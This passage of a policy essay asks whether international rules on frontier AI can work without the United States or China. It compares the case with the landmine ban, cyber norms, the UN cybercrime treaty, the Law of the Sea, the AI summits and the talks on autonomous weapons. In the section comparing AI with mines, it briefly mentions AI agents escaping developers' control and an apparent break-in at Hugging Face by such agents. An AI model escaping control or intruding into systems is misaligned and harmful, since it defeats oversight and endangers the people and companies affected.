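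The war weakened this effect, however, and the Hegseth memo removed most of what remained. Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons'* reports that the United States last used antipersonnel mines in Afghanistan in 2002. In March 2026, photographs from southern Iran appeared to show American antitank mines from a system that can also scatter antipersonnel mines, but analysts had not identified any of the latter. American commanders may have avoided antipersonnel mines for two decades partly because minefields are of little use to an army that relies on movement and air power.

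There is less sign that the treaty has influenced other countries outside it. Myanmar's armed forces have used mines every year since the campaign began reporting, and Russia has laid them across large parts of Ukraine since 2022. In the UN General Assembly, the annual resolution supporting the treaty received 173 votes in 2024, up from 142 in 1997. Only Russia voted against it, and the United States and India abstained. Voting for the resolution commits a country to nothing, but more than a dozen countries voted for it for some years and then joined the treaty.

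According to a review in E-International Relations, Bower found in his 2017 book that several states outside the mine ban treaty had partly adopted its norm and supported a complete ban at some future date. He also concluded that the treaty's expectations affected how great powers behaved. That was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, but the United States has since reversed its policy repeatedly, and Russia has used mines on a scale not seen for decades. The norm had much less influence on non-members once following it became inconvenient.

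#### The members that left

No state had withdrawn from the Mine Ban Treaty until 2025, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland did so, citing the threat from Russia. Their withdrawals took effect between 27 December 2025 and 20 February 2026. The five had supported the treaty for more than a decade and had condemned Russia's use of mines.

Military need does not fully explain why the three Baltic states and Poland decided to leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving, because newer weapons could do the job better. The head of Estonia's forces said in December 2024 that his country did not need to leave. Three months later the four countries' defence ministers together recommended withdrawal. The ministers may have wanted to reassure voters or signal resolve to Moscow. They also had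 a serious military argument, since Russian minefields had done much to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023.

Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, and production could begin by the end of 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. Poland, a former member of the treaty, would then have five times as many mines as the United States. Ukraine, which cannot lawfully leave the treaty during a war, declared that it was suspending it. The other members found that the treaty does not allow suspension, as Responsible Statecraft reports, but Ukraine has continued to make and use mines.

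In these cases a major power outside the treaty changed the conduct of the treaty's members, the opposite of what its supporters had hoped. The withdrawals also weakened allied pressure on Washington by leaving fewer partners to embarrass it. Before the withdrawals, 31 of NATO's 32 members belonged to the treaty, and 26 do now.

A few states have moved the other way. Lebanon joined the Mine Ban Treaty on 1 May 2026, during an armed conflict. For more than 20 years, its governments had shown interest in joining but cited the security situation as an obstacle (Human Rights Watch, *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). Lebanon is badly contaminated with mines and says it has never produced or exported them, so it gains from clearance aid and gives up little.

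### With the adversaries at the table

UN talks on cyber security suggest a different approach. The Indian Express concludes from them that governments can agree on consensus norms only when the principal adversaries take part. The UN first convened a Group of Governmental Experts on the subject in 2004, with American, Russian and Chinese members. In 2015 the group agreed on 11 voluntary norms, which the General Assembly endorsed. The norms include not attacking other states' critical infrastructure, not knowingly letting anyone use a state's territory for wrongful acts online, and reporting vulnerabilities responsibly.

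The next group broke down in 2017 over self-defence and the laws of war. The Assembly then set up two parallel forums, a Russian-sponsored one open to all members and an American-backed group of experts. Both reaffirmed the 11 norms in 2021, a notable achievement given the poor relations between their sponsors.

The newspaper's lesson is partly true by definition, since a text the adversaries have not agreed on is not a consensus among them. Whether the norms held is a separate question. Russia's expert helped write the norm against attacking critical infrastructure. In December 2015, a few months after the experts finished their list, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

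Because Russia took part in the cyber talks, Western governments can cite a rule it accepted when they accuse it of attacking a power grid, whereas an American official criticised by campaigners over mines can reply that the United States never agreed to the ban. But negotiating with adversaries took longer, as the cyber experts needed 11 years to produce voluntary norms, while the Ottawa process produced a binding ban in 14 months. The Indian Express concedes that a decade is too long for AI, but adds that even unenforced norms build habits of consultation and a common language.

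### Whether frontier AI is more like a mine or a bomb

The cases suggest that a rule made without a major power is most likely to change that power's conduct when the conduct is worth little to it, others can see violations, and it can get much the same result in another way. Anyone applying these conditions to frontier AI must first split it into separate activities.

| Activity | Value to a holdout | Visibility of violations | Substitute |
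|---|---|---|---|
| Testing bombs in the atmosphere | High | High, through fallout | Underground tests |
| Possessing nuclear weapons | Very high | Tests are visible, stockpiles much less so | An ally's protection, for some |
| Using antipersonnel mines | Modest, but higher on a threatened border | Fairly high, through victims and remnants | Artillery, drones, mines that a soldier sets off |
| Training the most capable AI models | Very high, both military and commercial | Low | None that is equally capable |
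| Releasing a model without outside testing | A head start over competitors | Partial, since the release is public | Testing first and releasing later |

The comparison with landmines rests on the last row. Landmines were easy to condemn because they explode without any person deciding whom to hurt, and an AI agent that escapes its developers' control could be condemned on similar grounds. In both cases, most of the likely victims are civilians. A government that demanded outside testing would be asking developers to give up some speed, much as the mine ban required armies to use other weapons.

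AI companies may also be easier to influence than armies. They sell to the public in countries that support the Call and compete for researchers who have their own views about safety. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked the Security Council for international safeguards, while campaigners against mines had no such help from the biggest armies.

Investors, however, might not drop an AI laboratory as Norway's fund dropped the mine maker Singapore Technologies Engineering. In November 2025 the parliament of Norway, one of the two countries that launched the Call, suspended the fund's ethical exclusions pending a review. The finance minister had warned that the existing rules could force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies. Those companies make up a large part of pension funds' holdings, so they would be harder to drop than Singapore Technologies Engineering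 was.

Stigma also depends on people recognising the offence. Hundreds of millions of people use AI, so a campaign would have to condemn a particular practice, as the mine campaign condemned one kind of weapon and left antitank mines alone. A photograph of an exploded mine needs little explanation, but governments still have no shared definition of an AI incident, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. Outsiders learned about the break-in at Hugging Face because the company disclosed it. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, foreign governments might never have heard about it.

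The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is strongest for the training of the most capable models. The United States and China each fear what the other could do with a decisive lead, and neither has an ally that could replace its frontier models. Three states endured decades of exclusion to keep or obtain nuclear weapons, and American companies are investing far more in AI than India stood to lose in reactor sales. The Tribune interprets the White House's preference for the term "super intelligence" as a sign that both governments now see frontier AI as a matter of strategic stability, more like nuclear command than software trade. The Tribune may be reading too much into the term, since the treasury secretary runs the American side of the dialogue alongside trade talks.

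If AI training is like nuclear weapons in this respect, a halt to it without the United States or China would be unlikely to change what either does. The halt could also lose members. Poland and Finland gave up a ban they had supported once they felt threatened by a country outside the ban that ignored it, and a country with a promising AI industry might leave a halt for the same reason.

Franklin (2026), writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for debate about how to do the most good, is more hopeful about less drastic rules. He thinks middle powers could set mandatory requirements for every model sold in their territory and bring China into some common safeguards. If Chinese companies could compete under those safeguards, American companies that favour caution would have a stronger case at home. An American administration after 2028 that wanted to repair its alliances might then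 join.

None of the three treaties fully tests this idea, because there was no case in which one leading rival accepted a rule and the other refused it. The mine ban gives some indication of what a friendlier administration might do. Obama and Biden both moved American policy towards the treaty, but neither signed it or asked the Senate for its consent, and their restrictions lasted only until the next administration reversed them. American AI rules that a future president adopted in the same way would be just as easy to cancel.

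## Who sets the agenda when talks start early

Rules that don't change what the United States or China does today may still shape the treaty that either is offered in ten years. Negotiators usually work from existing text if there is any, and some early choices become hard to change later, which political scientists call lock-in.

People worry about lock-in for opposite reasons. Some fear that governments that start early will settle on terms that key states find unacceptable, so that the United States or China would later have to accept those terms or insist on reopening them. That is a reason for Norway and Kenya to wait. Others fear that a government that boycotts the talks leaves the drafting to its rivals, which is a reason for Washington to attend. Neither fear matters much unless first drafts are hard to change.

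### How early choices last

The choice of forum determines who votes and which officials attend. The UN General Assembly does much of its work in committees, including the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and the Second Committee, which handles economic questions and development. Delegates who discuss AI in the Second Committee will mostly talk about poorer countries' access to the technology. Arms control diplomats in the First Committee would spend more time on what inspectors could verify.

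Few governments take part in these early choices. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that companies and civil society groups attend many AI forums, but states keep the decisive say over the agenda and the negotiations. Only a few states participate continuously in the most significant forums. In 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General looked at seven prominent initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none.

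Whoever writes the first draft gains a further advantage. Suppose 180 states attend a conference where changing the chair's draft takes a two-thirds majority. A clause in the draft survives if 61 states defend it, but adding the same clause would take 120 votes. Under a consensus rule, a single state can block a change, although it can also block the whole text.

Definitions last because other rules depend on them. If a treaty defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, members will design their reporting forms, inspections and chip registers around that number. A state that joins later and would rather regulate models by what they can do must then ask the other members to redo that work.

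Subjects that the first negotiators leave out are also hard to add later, since adding them usually takes a new mandate. Military AI is one example. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024, and the treaty does not cover national defence.

### The cybercrime treaty that Russia began

The Council of Europe also produced the first international treaty on cybercrime, the Budapest Convention of 2001. Council members wrote it with the United States, Canada and Japan. Russia, then a member of the Council, refused to sign and wanted a UN treaty instead. It objected in particular to a clause that in some cases lets investigators obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government.

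In December 2018 the UN General Assembly voted by 94 to 59 to ask the Secretary-General for a report on countries' views about cybercrime. On 27 December 2019 it voted by 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to adopt a Russian resolution that set up a committee to draft a cybercrime convention. The United States and the members of the European Union voted against it, arguing that a new treaty would duplicate the Budapest Convention and could help governments police online speech.

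The states that lost the 2019 vote joined the talks and secured an important rule before drafting began. In 2021 Brazil proposed that, if consensus failed, the committee should decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority instead of a simple majority, and the Assembly agreed. The 79 states that had backed Russia in 2019 made up 57% of those voting for or against, so the same coalition could have won any vote that needed a simple majority, but none that needed two thirds.

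The committee first met to negotiate on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia had submitted a draft with more than 20 offences, including some on extremism and other kinds of speech. The final treaty has 11. Most, such as illegal access to a computer system and interference with data, closely follow the Budapest Convention. Western governments also won a clause that bars interpreting the treaty as permitting the suppression of human rights, and another that lets a state refuse to help prosecute someone for political opinions. On the last day of the talks, Iran asked the committee to delete the human rights clause and lost by 102 votes to 23. Russia complained that the text had too many safeguards but did not block it, and the Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024.

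So the state that launched the negotiation did not control the result. The Budapest Convention, which others had written two decades earlier without Russia's consent, had more influence on the list of crimes than Russia's own draft. This is encouraging for the governments behind the September Call, since it suggests that a good early text can remain influential even if a rival later moves the subject to another forum. But prosecutors had used the Budapest Convention for 20 years by then, and its members had enough votes in the negotiation to defend it. A draft AI treaty that nobody had yet applied would have less influence.

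Russia got part of what it wanted in the treaty's provisions on sharing electronic evidence, which extend beyond the 11 offences to any "serious crime", meaning any offence punishable by four or more years in prison. *Countries are hiding censorship in ‘cybercrime’ bills*, from the American free-speech group FIRE, argues that many countries imprison people for what they say, and that governments could lengthen sentences to make such cases qualify. One of its examples is a Malaysian bill that would punish some computer-generated content with up to seven years in prison, and that critics fear could apply to satire. A state that disapproves of a prosecution can refuse to help, but two governments that both punish dissent have no reason to refuse each other.

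Some of the offences that the drafters left out may also return, because the Assembly asked the same committee to negotiate a supplementary protocol on additional crimes. Governments have also not settled how the treaty's own conference will run. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that a session in January 2026 failed to agree on the rules for outside groups, including how long they could keep observer status, when they could speak, and whether they could mention the situation in a particular country. Critics could use the negotiations over these procedures to contest points they lost in the treaty.

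The convention had 95 signatures and three ratifications in early November 2026, according to Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026). It needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. In September, The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (2026) listed the three states as Vietnam, Qatar and Azerbaijan, so the country that started the process is not among them. The European Union, Britain, France and China have signed, as did Canada in the summer of 2026. The United States says it is still reviewing the treaty, FIRE notes. American negotiators thus helped improve a treaty that their government may never join, though their work still benefits people in countries that do.

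### The seabed rules that were rewritten for the holdouts

The Law of the Sea Convention is the better test of whether an early text can permanently deter a key state. In 1970 the General Assembly declared the deep seabed beyond national waters to be the common heritage of mankind. That seabed holds metal-rich nodules, and many people then expected mining to begin soon. Negotiations on a treaty covering all uses of the ocean ran from 1973 to 1982, and the United States took part throughout.

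The drafting of the seabed rules, known as Part XI, shows how much power a chair can have. In 1977 delegates worked out a compromise in informal talks led by Jens Evensen, a Norwegian minister. Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the seabed committee, then issued an official text that differed from the compromise on several points. Elliot Richardson, who led the American delegation, called the text fundamentally unacceptable. Later sessions resolved many of the American objections, but Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 and ordered a review of the whole treaty. His government wanted more changes than the other delegations would accept.

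On 30 April 1982 the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and that July Reagan announced that he would not sign, citing the seabed rules. Britain and West Germany did not sign either.

For years, nearly all the ratifications came from developing countries. They were on course to have a seabed authority without most of the states that could pay for it or mine the seabed. In 1990 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, began informal consultations to find out what the holdouts wanted. The sixtieth ratification came in November 1993, so the convention would enter into force a year later. With that deadline approaching, the General Assembly adopted an agreement on 28 July 1994 that was described as "implementation" but changed Part XI in substance. The vote was 121 to none, with 7 abstentions.

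| Subject | Text of 1982 | Agreement of 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Mining technology | Companies must sell it to the authority's own mining enterprise on request | No such duty |
| Output | Ceiling on production, to protect mines on land | No ceiling |
| The authority's mining enterprise | States help to pay for its first mine | States owe it no money, and it must start through joint ventures |
| Council seat | For the largest consumer of the minerals | For the state with the largest economy in 1994, which was the United States |
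| Later revision | Could bind states that objected | Those provisions no longer apply |

Most of the industrial holdouts then joined, Germany within months and Japan, France and Britain by 1997. President Clinton's government signed the 1994 agreement and sent the convention to the Senate. A Senate committee approved the convention in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate has never voted on it. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, just enough to deny it the two-thirds majority it needs. Some still objected to paying royalties to an international body, a requirement the 1994 agreement had left in place. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for American companies to mine the seabed, including in international waters.

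People who fear poor early terms can point to the 12 years between the convention's adoption and its repair, and to the United States' continued absence from it. But waiting for American participation before starting would not have avoided the problem, because the United States negotiated the 1982 text for nine years and turned against it after an election. The terms could also be changed later, since developing countries lost little by giving them up when metal prices had fallen and nobody was mining the deep seabed. AI developers are already at work, so a dozen years of bad rules for AI would matter much more.

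### The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The main series of AI summits began with both key states present. The British government hosted the first in 2023 and invited China, although some British politicians objected. It chose the safety of frontier AI as the subject, and each later host chose its own. The 2023 participants signed a declaration that mentioned enormous opportunities but also possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Natorski finds this pairing in many international texts on AI.

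| Summit | Subject | Who endorsed the main text | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 27 countries and the EU, in a ministers' statement | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | "Action", including jobs, investment and AI in the public interest | About 60 countries, including China and India | United States, Britain |
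| New Delhi, February 2026 | "Impact", above all on development | Almost 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Neither leading AI power |

The countries that refused to sign changed from summit to summit. China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the ministers' statement. Nine months later it signed in Paris, where the United States refused to. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said in Paris that he was there to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety. Britain, which had started the summit series to address safety, also declined to sign, partly because it thought the Paris text said too little about national security. In New Delhi the United States endorsed a broad, voluntary declaration in the same week that Kratsios rejected global governance.

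On 10 November 2026 the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that reviews the field about every five years, concluded that talks on AI safety since Bletchley had brought no progress, and that declarations from such meetings had neither legal force nor any effect as norms. Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, reported the findings, citing Japan's Yomiuri. AI100's researchers also found that the focus had moved from safety to economic benefit. They blamed the United States and China for treating AI as a race they must win, and thought that rules would be possible only if the two cooperated.

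"No progress" is too strong if it covers everything the summits started. Bletchley led to an international scientific report on AI safety, which researchers have since updated, and Britain set up its testing institute around the same time. At Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. These commitments are voluntary, but people can check whether a company has published its framework. The evidence supports AI100 on the move away from safety, though rivalry between the two leaders is only part of the explanation. France wanted to attract investment, India wanted to speak for developing countries, and as hosts they could choose the programme.

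The summits therefore had the opposite problem from lock-in. Britain started early and chose the subject, but within 15 months another host had replaced that subject. No state had given the series a mandate, and it had no permanent staff to carry unfinished work from one meeting to the next. If the governments behind the Call want safety to remain the subject, holding the first meeting will not be enough.

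### Two groupings, each with its own agenda

While the summits moved from subject to subject, the United States and China each began to organise other countries. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. A year later 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed up, according to the Associated Press' *As the U.S. and China Form AI Blocs, Countries Are Increasingly Torn* (2026). Chinese officials promote its openness, and members such as Kazakhstan hope for a say in global AI standards. China can also offer money and technology. AidData, an American research laboratory, has found official Chinese grants or loans for AI-related projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries.

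Pax Silica began in December 2025, when the United States and five partners signed its founding declaration, and it has grown since. Because it deals with supply chains, it brings together countries that have chips, minerals, energy or capital. On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced that the United States and nine other members had signed the San Francisco Declaration. VOA lists the nine as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories agreed to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology and to protect ports, energy supplies and computer networks, and they called for coordinated action against economic coercion.

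Chinese state media present this as an attempt to divide the world. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* argues that excluding China would raise costs for everyone and that a political pact cannot undo an industry spread across many countries. The newspaper also quotes a January analysis by Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, which called the founding document a declaration of principles "still without an implementation mechanism". The criticism was fair in January, and the November declaration only partly addresses it. The newspaper does not judge China's own organisation by the same standard.

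Pax Silica is meant to secure the materials and machines for AI, and the Chinese organisation is meant to spread the technology and agree on standards for it. Neither was set up to limit what its leading member's laboratories may build, so a government worried about losing control of advanced systems could join both and find that its main concern was not on either agenda.

Joining both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation is also becoming harder. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and the Chinese organisation about three weeks later. Indonesia has joined the Chinese organisation and wants to belong to both, and Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, is considering joining the Chinese one. But the State Department told Associated Press that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while taking a substantive part in initiatives that advance "a competing vision for super intelligence".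 Reuters found the same warning in a draft letter in August.

The warning is aimed at China's organisation, but it is vague enough that American officials could apply it to a treaty conference they disliked. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates would have the most to lose, because they signed both the Call and the San Francisco Declaration. However, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Associated Press that competition between the blocs gives power to "swing countries". A government that both sides want to recruit could ask for incident reporting or access to test methods in return, instead of chips or loans. There is little sign yet that any of them has done so.

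### The committee vote of November 2026

UN resolutions on AI used to pass easily. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted the first, which the United States drafted and 123 countries sponsored, including China, according to the British newspaper Morning Star. That July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity, with about 140 countries in support. In August 2025 it created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus. At that meeting, Iraq, speaking for a large group of developing countries, said their flexibility should not be mistaken for giving up their priorities, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

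The agreement broke down over the following months. Late in 2025 the United States voted against a resolution on military AI, having supported a similar one the year before. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US warning that the text could be a first step on an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. American officials feared lock-in, and objected less to what the resolution required than to where it might lead. In February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members and lost by 117 to 2.

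Russia, which had also voted against the military resolution, then submitted its own draft on support for the panel and the dialogue to the Second Committee. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Under the draft's 13 points, the Assembly would affirm the UN's role in discussing non-military AI for development. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations, calls for wider access to the technology, and excludes military uses.

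The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes's report of the UN's 25 November press release. Russian media give 42 abstentions. China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Qatar voted in favour, according to Nakanune, a Russian news site citing the state agency TASS. India and Qatar had signed the San Francisco Declaration only days before.

The opponents gave different reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches, and Britain said the vote itself proved there was no consensus. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the sponsors were trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before its substantive discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly about procedure. Norway also voted against. Many of these governments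 support the panel and the dialogue, so they were voting against Russia's attempt to define their purpose.

Russia's UN deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused them of using pretexts to delay important decisions. The charge is less convincing because the draft mostly restates aims and contains no decision that delay could hurt. Zambia raised a more practical problem when it abstained, saying that developing countries had no secure funding to participate meaningfully in the next dialogue. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies.

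The result resembles the 2019 cybercrime vote, when Russia also had 79 votes against about 60. Unlike the cybercrime resolution, the AI draft does not start a negotiation, but the cybercrime treaty also began with a harmless request for a report. If Russia or another state next proposed a mandate to negotiate, the American government could vote against it and then join the drafting, as it did after the 2019 vote, or it could treat the talks as illegitimate and stay away. Under a two-thirds rule, staying away would make it easier for the other states to win, because only the votes of states that are present count.

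Some of the governments behind the Call voted with the losing side in the Assembly in November, and the group would need support from many of the 79 to win a mandate there for talks on safety. The 79 want access to the technology and a seat in the forums where others write the rules. The Call already partly meets these demands, and funding delegates from countries such as Zambia would cost little compared with any treaty.

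Time for such bargaining is short. The full Assembly was due to consider the Russian draft in December. At the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, the panel warned in a report that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI, according to IISD (2026), a sustainable development institute. The second dialogue is in New York in May 2027, and the panel's first full annual report should be ready by then. The panel's mandate is to assess the science, not to prescribe policy, according to CADE, a civil society project on digital governance. Any proposal for binding rules will therefore have to come from a government, and Russia was the one with a draft ready in November.

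## Why early agreements tend to be weak

Political scientists use "depth" to mean how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Each added duty gives some government a reason to stay out, so negotiators often have to choose between a strict treaty with few members and a loose one with many. This choice is especially hard when talks open while a key state is reluctant, because the state negotiators most want is usually the one that will accept the least.

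### What the least willing state will accept

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal proposed the "law of the least ambitious programme" in a 1980 book on fishing in the north-east Atlantic, where governments had to agree on quotas. According to this law, if a measure needs the consent of every significant party, and governments judge it purely on its own merits, they will adopt only what the least enthusiastic party accepts.

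An example with invented numbers shows the effects of different decision rules. Five states would accept at most 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units of restraint on some activity. Each state joins any treaty that requires no more restraint than it would accept, and states outside the treaty do not restrain the activity.

| Limit in the treaty | States that join | Total restraint | Restraint by the least restrained state |
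|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

Under consensus, the five states can adopt a limit of strictness 2. Under a two-thirds rule, four states can adopt a limit of 4, and under a simple majority, three can adopt a limit of 6. If the states' efforts simply add up, the three-member treaty achieves the most of the five possible treaties, and the consensus treaty achieves little more than half as much. If the goal depends on the weakest participant, as a halt to dangerous training might, only the consensus treaty achieves anything. People who complain about weak consensus texts usually have in mind goals for which efforts add up.

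Underdal's law assumes that governments judge a measure only on its merits. Other states can therefore get a stronger consensus text than the least willing state would otherwise accept by offering that state something unrelated in return. States without nuclear weapons, for example, accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it promised them help with civilian nuclear power.

### Why a good record can mean an easy treaty

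In the early 1990s several legal scholars pointed out that states usually keep their treaty promises, even with little threat of punishment. They concluded that governments could rely on advice, reporting and technical help to secure compliance with future treaties too. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally good but rejected this conclusion. Governments choose which treaties to write, and Downs and colleagues argued that compliance is often high because the treaties require little of them.

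If eight out of ten treaties require states to do only what they were already doing, every state may comply with them. If the other two require real sacrifice and only 40% of states comply, the average compliance rate is still 88%, mostly because of the eight easy treaties.

In 1985, for example, a group of states agreed to reduce sulphur pollution in Europe, which causes acid rain, by cutting their emissions 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. All 21 that joined met the target, and together they cut emissions by more than half. But France had already cut its emissions by more than 30% when it signed, largely because nuclear plants were replacing oil and coal. Britain and Poland, two of the largest emitters, stayed out.

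An AI treaty could easily have the same flaw. If it required governments to make their leading developers publish a safety framework, compliance would be high from the start, because most of those developers already publish one. Supporters could cite this compliance for years before anyone noticed that no developer had changed its behaviour.

### A small start, or different duties

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that a group that starts with the states most eager to cooperate, then admits others in order of eagerness, will end up with deeper cooperation than one that includes everyone from the outset.

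In the example above, the three keenest states could agree by consensus on a limit of 6. If the state that prefers 4 applies later, it must accept that limit or stay out. The consensus rule would have lowered the limit if all five states had started together, but now it protects the limit by letting the founders refuse to reopen the text. The European Union grew roughly in this way. Six countries founded its first community in 1951. Britain stayed out until 1973, when it joined and had to accept a farm policy that the existing members had already written.

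Britain applied because exclusion from a large market was costly. The argument for starting small depends on outsiders losing something by staying out, and many AI goals do not meet that condition. Barrett's free riders do better outside a working treaty, so they do not seek to join. Starting small therefore suits a halt much less well than it suits rules that give members something outsiders lack, such as access to customers or a test certificate that other countries recognise.

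Not all theoretical work is as pessimistic as Barrett's about growth. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models members who cooperate only partly, and finds that a small climate coalition can grow large over time. It also finds a trade-off between narrow, deep agreements that last and broad, shallow ones that do not. Such a model can show that growth is possible, but not that governments will behave this way over AI.

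Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that the trade-off between breadth and depth follows from assuming that every member must adopt an identical policy. If members may take on different duties, the trade-off disappears for a broad class of problems. If each of the five states in the table accepted its own maximum, all five would belong and their restraint would total 30 instead of 18.

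Trade negotiators have long let countries make different commitments. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, each country bound itself to its own list of tariffs. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of world trade rules, quotes Gilligan's observation that there is no trace of the agreement's founders debating whether to seek more members or deeper commitments. The sulphur treaties moved in the same direction in 1994, when European governments replaced a uniform 30% cut with a separate target for each country. Britain, which had refused the uniform cut, accepted a cut of 80% by 2010, while Greece had to do very little.

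If an agreement gives countries different duties, each government has a reason to understate what it can bear when others are setting its share, and voters in a country with much heavier duties than a rival will ask why. Different duties also don't help if a single unrestrained laboratory could cause a catastrophe. They could work well for reporting or testing, where a country with no frontier AI developers has little to report anyway.

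Depth may also be too crude an idea. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) examined its components separately in global environmental treaties. Specific obligations discouraged participation, monitoring and enforcement did not, and promises of assistance attracted members. This suggests that negotiators worried about membership should consider less specific obligations or offers of assistance before cutting inspections. However, inspecting a data centre reveals much more than inspecting a river, so inspections may discourage participation more in an AI agreement.

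### Autonomous weapons and the verb "negotiate"

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, and their agreed approach to autonomous weapons has changed slowly.

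| Date | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|
| May 2014 | Experts meet informally for four days |
| December 2016 | A formal group of government experts will recommend options |
| November 2019 | 11 guiding principles |
| December 2021 | The group will consider possible measures, after a push to negotiate a treaty fails |
| November 2023 | The group will write elements of an instrument without deciding its legal nature |
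| November 2026 | The group will develop an instrument by 2028, still without deciding its legal nature |

The last entry comes from the convention's review conference, held every five years. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged a one-year mandate and blamed the years of stalemate largely on states that had used the consensus rule to block progress.

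The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights that held up the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). It ended just before five in the morning on 21 November. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that the parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will recommend in 2028 whether their instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

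This closely fits Underdal's law. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans had sought a statement everyone could accept. *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a summary of the Guardian's report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, adds that the United States also hesitated over a binding treaty. The American delegation proposed taking five years to agree on a mandate, according to the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine. In late September the agency had reported that American and Russian delegates in Geneva spent about 15 hours amending a draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike.

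Consensus decision-making only partly explains why early agreements are weak. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that opposed a new binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement. Germany had signed the Call for control of frontier AI two months earlier. A government may want firm international rules for other countries' laboratories but none for its own arms industry, and a different voting procedure would not change that.

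China, by contrast, declared itself open to a new protocol. This is less of a concession than it sounds, because in 2022 China proposed to ban only weapons that meet all five of its criteria: lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to evolve on their own. Few armies would want such a weapon. A state can support a binding treaty without giving anything up if it defines what is banned narrowly enough, and Downs and colleagues would expect it to comply perfectly.

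#### Moving to a forum that votes

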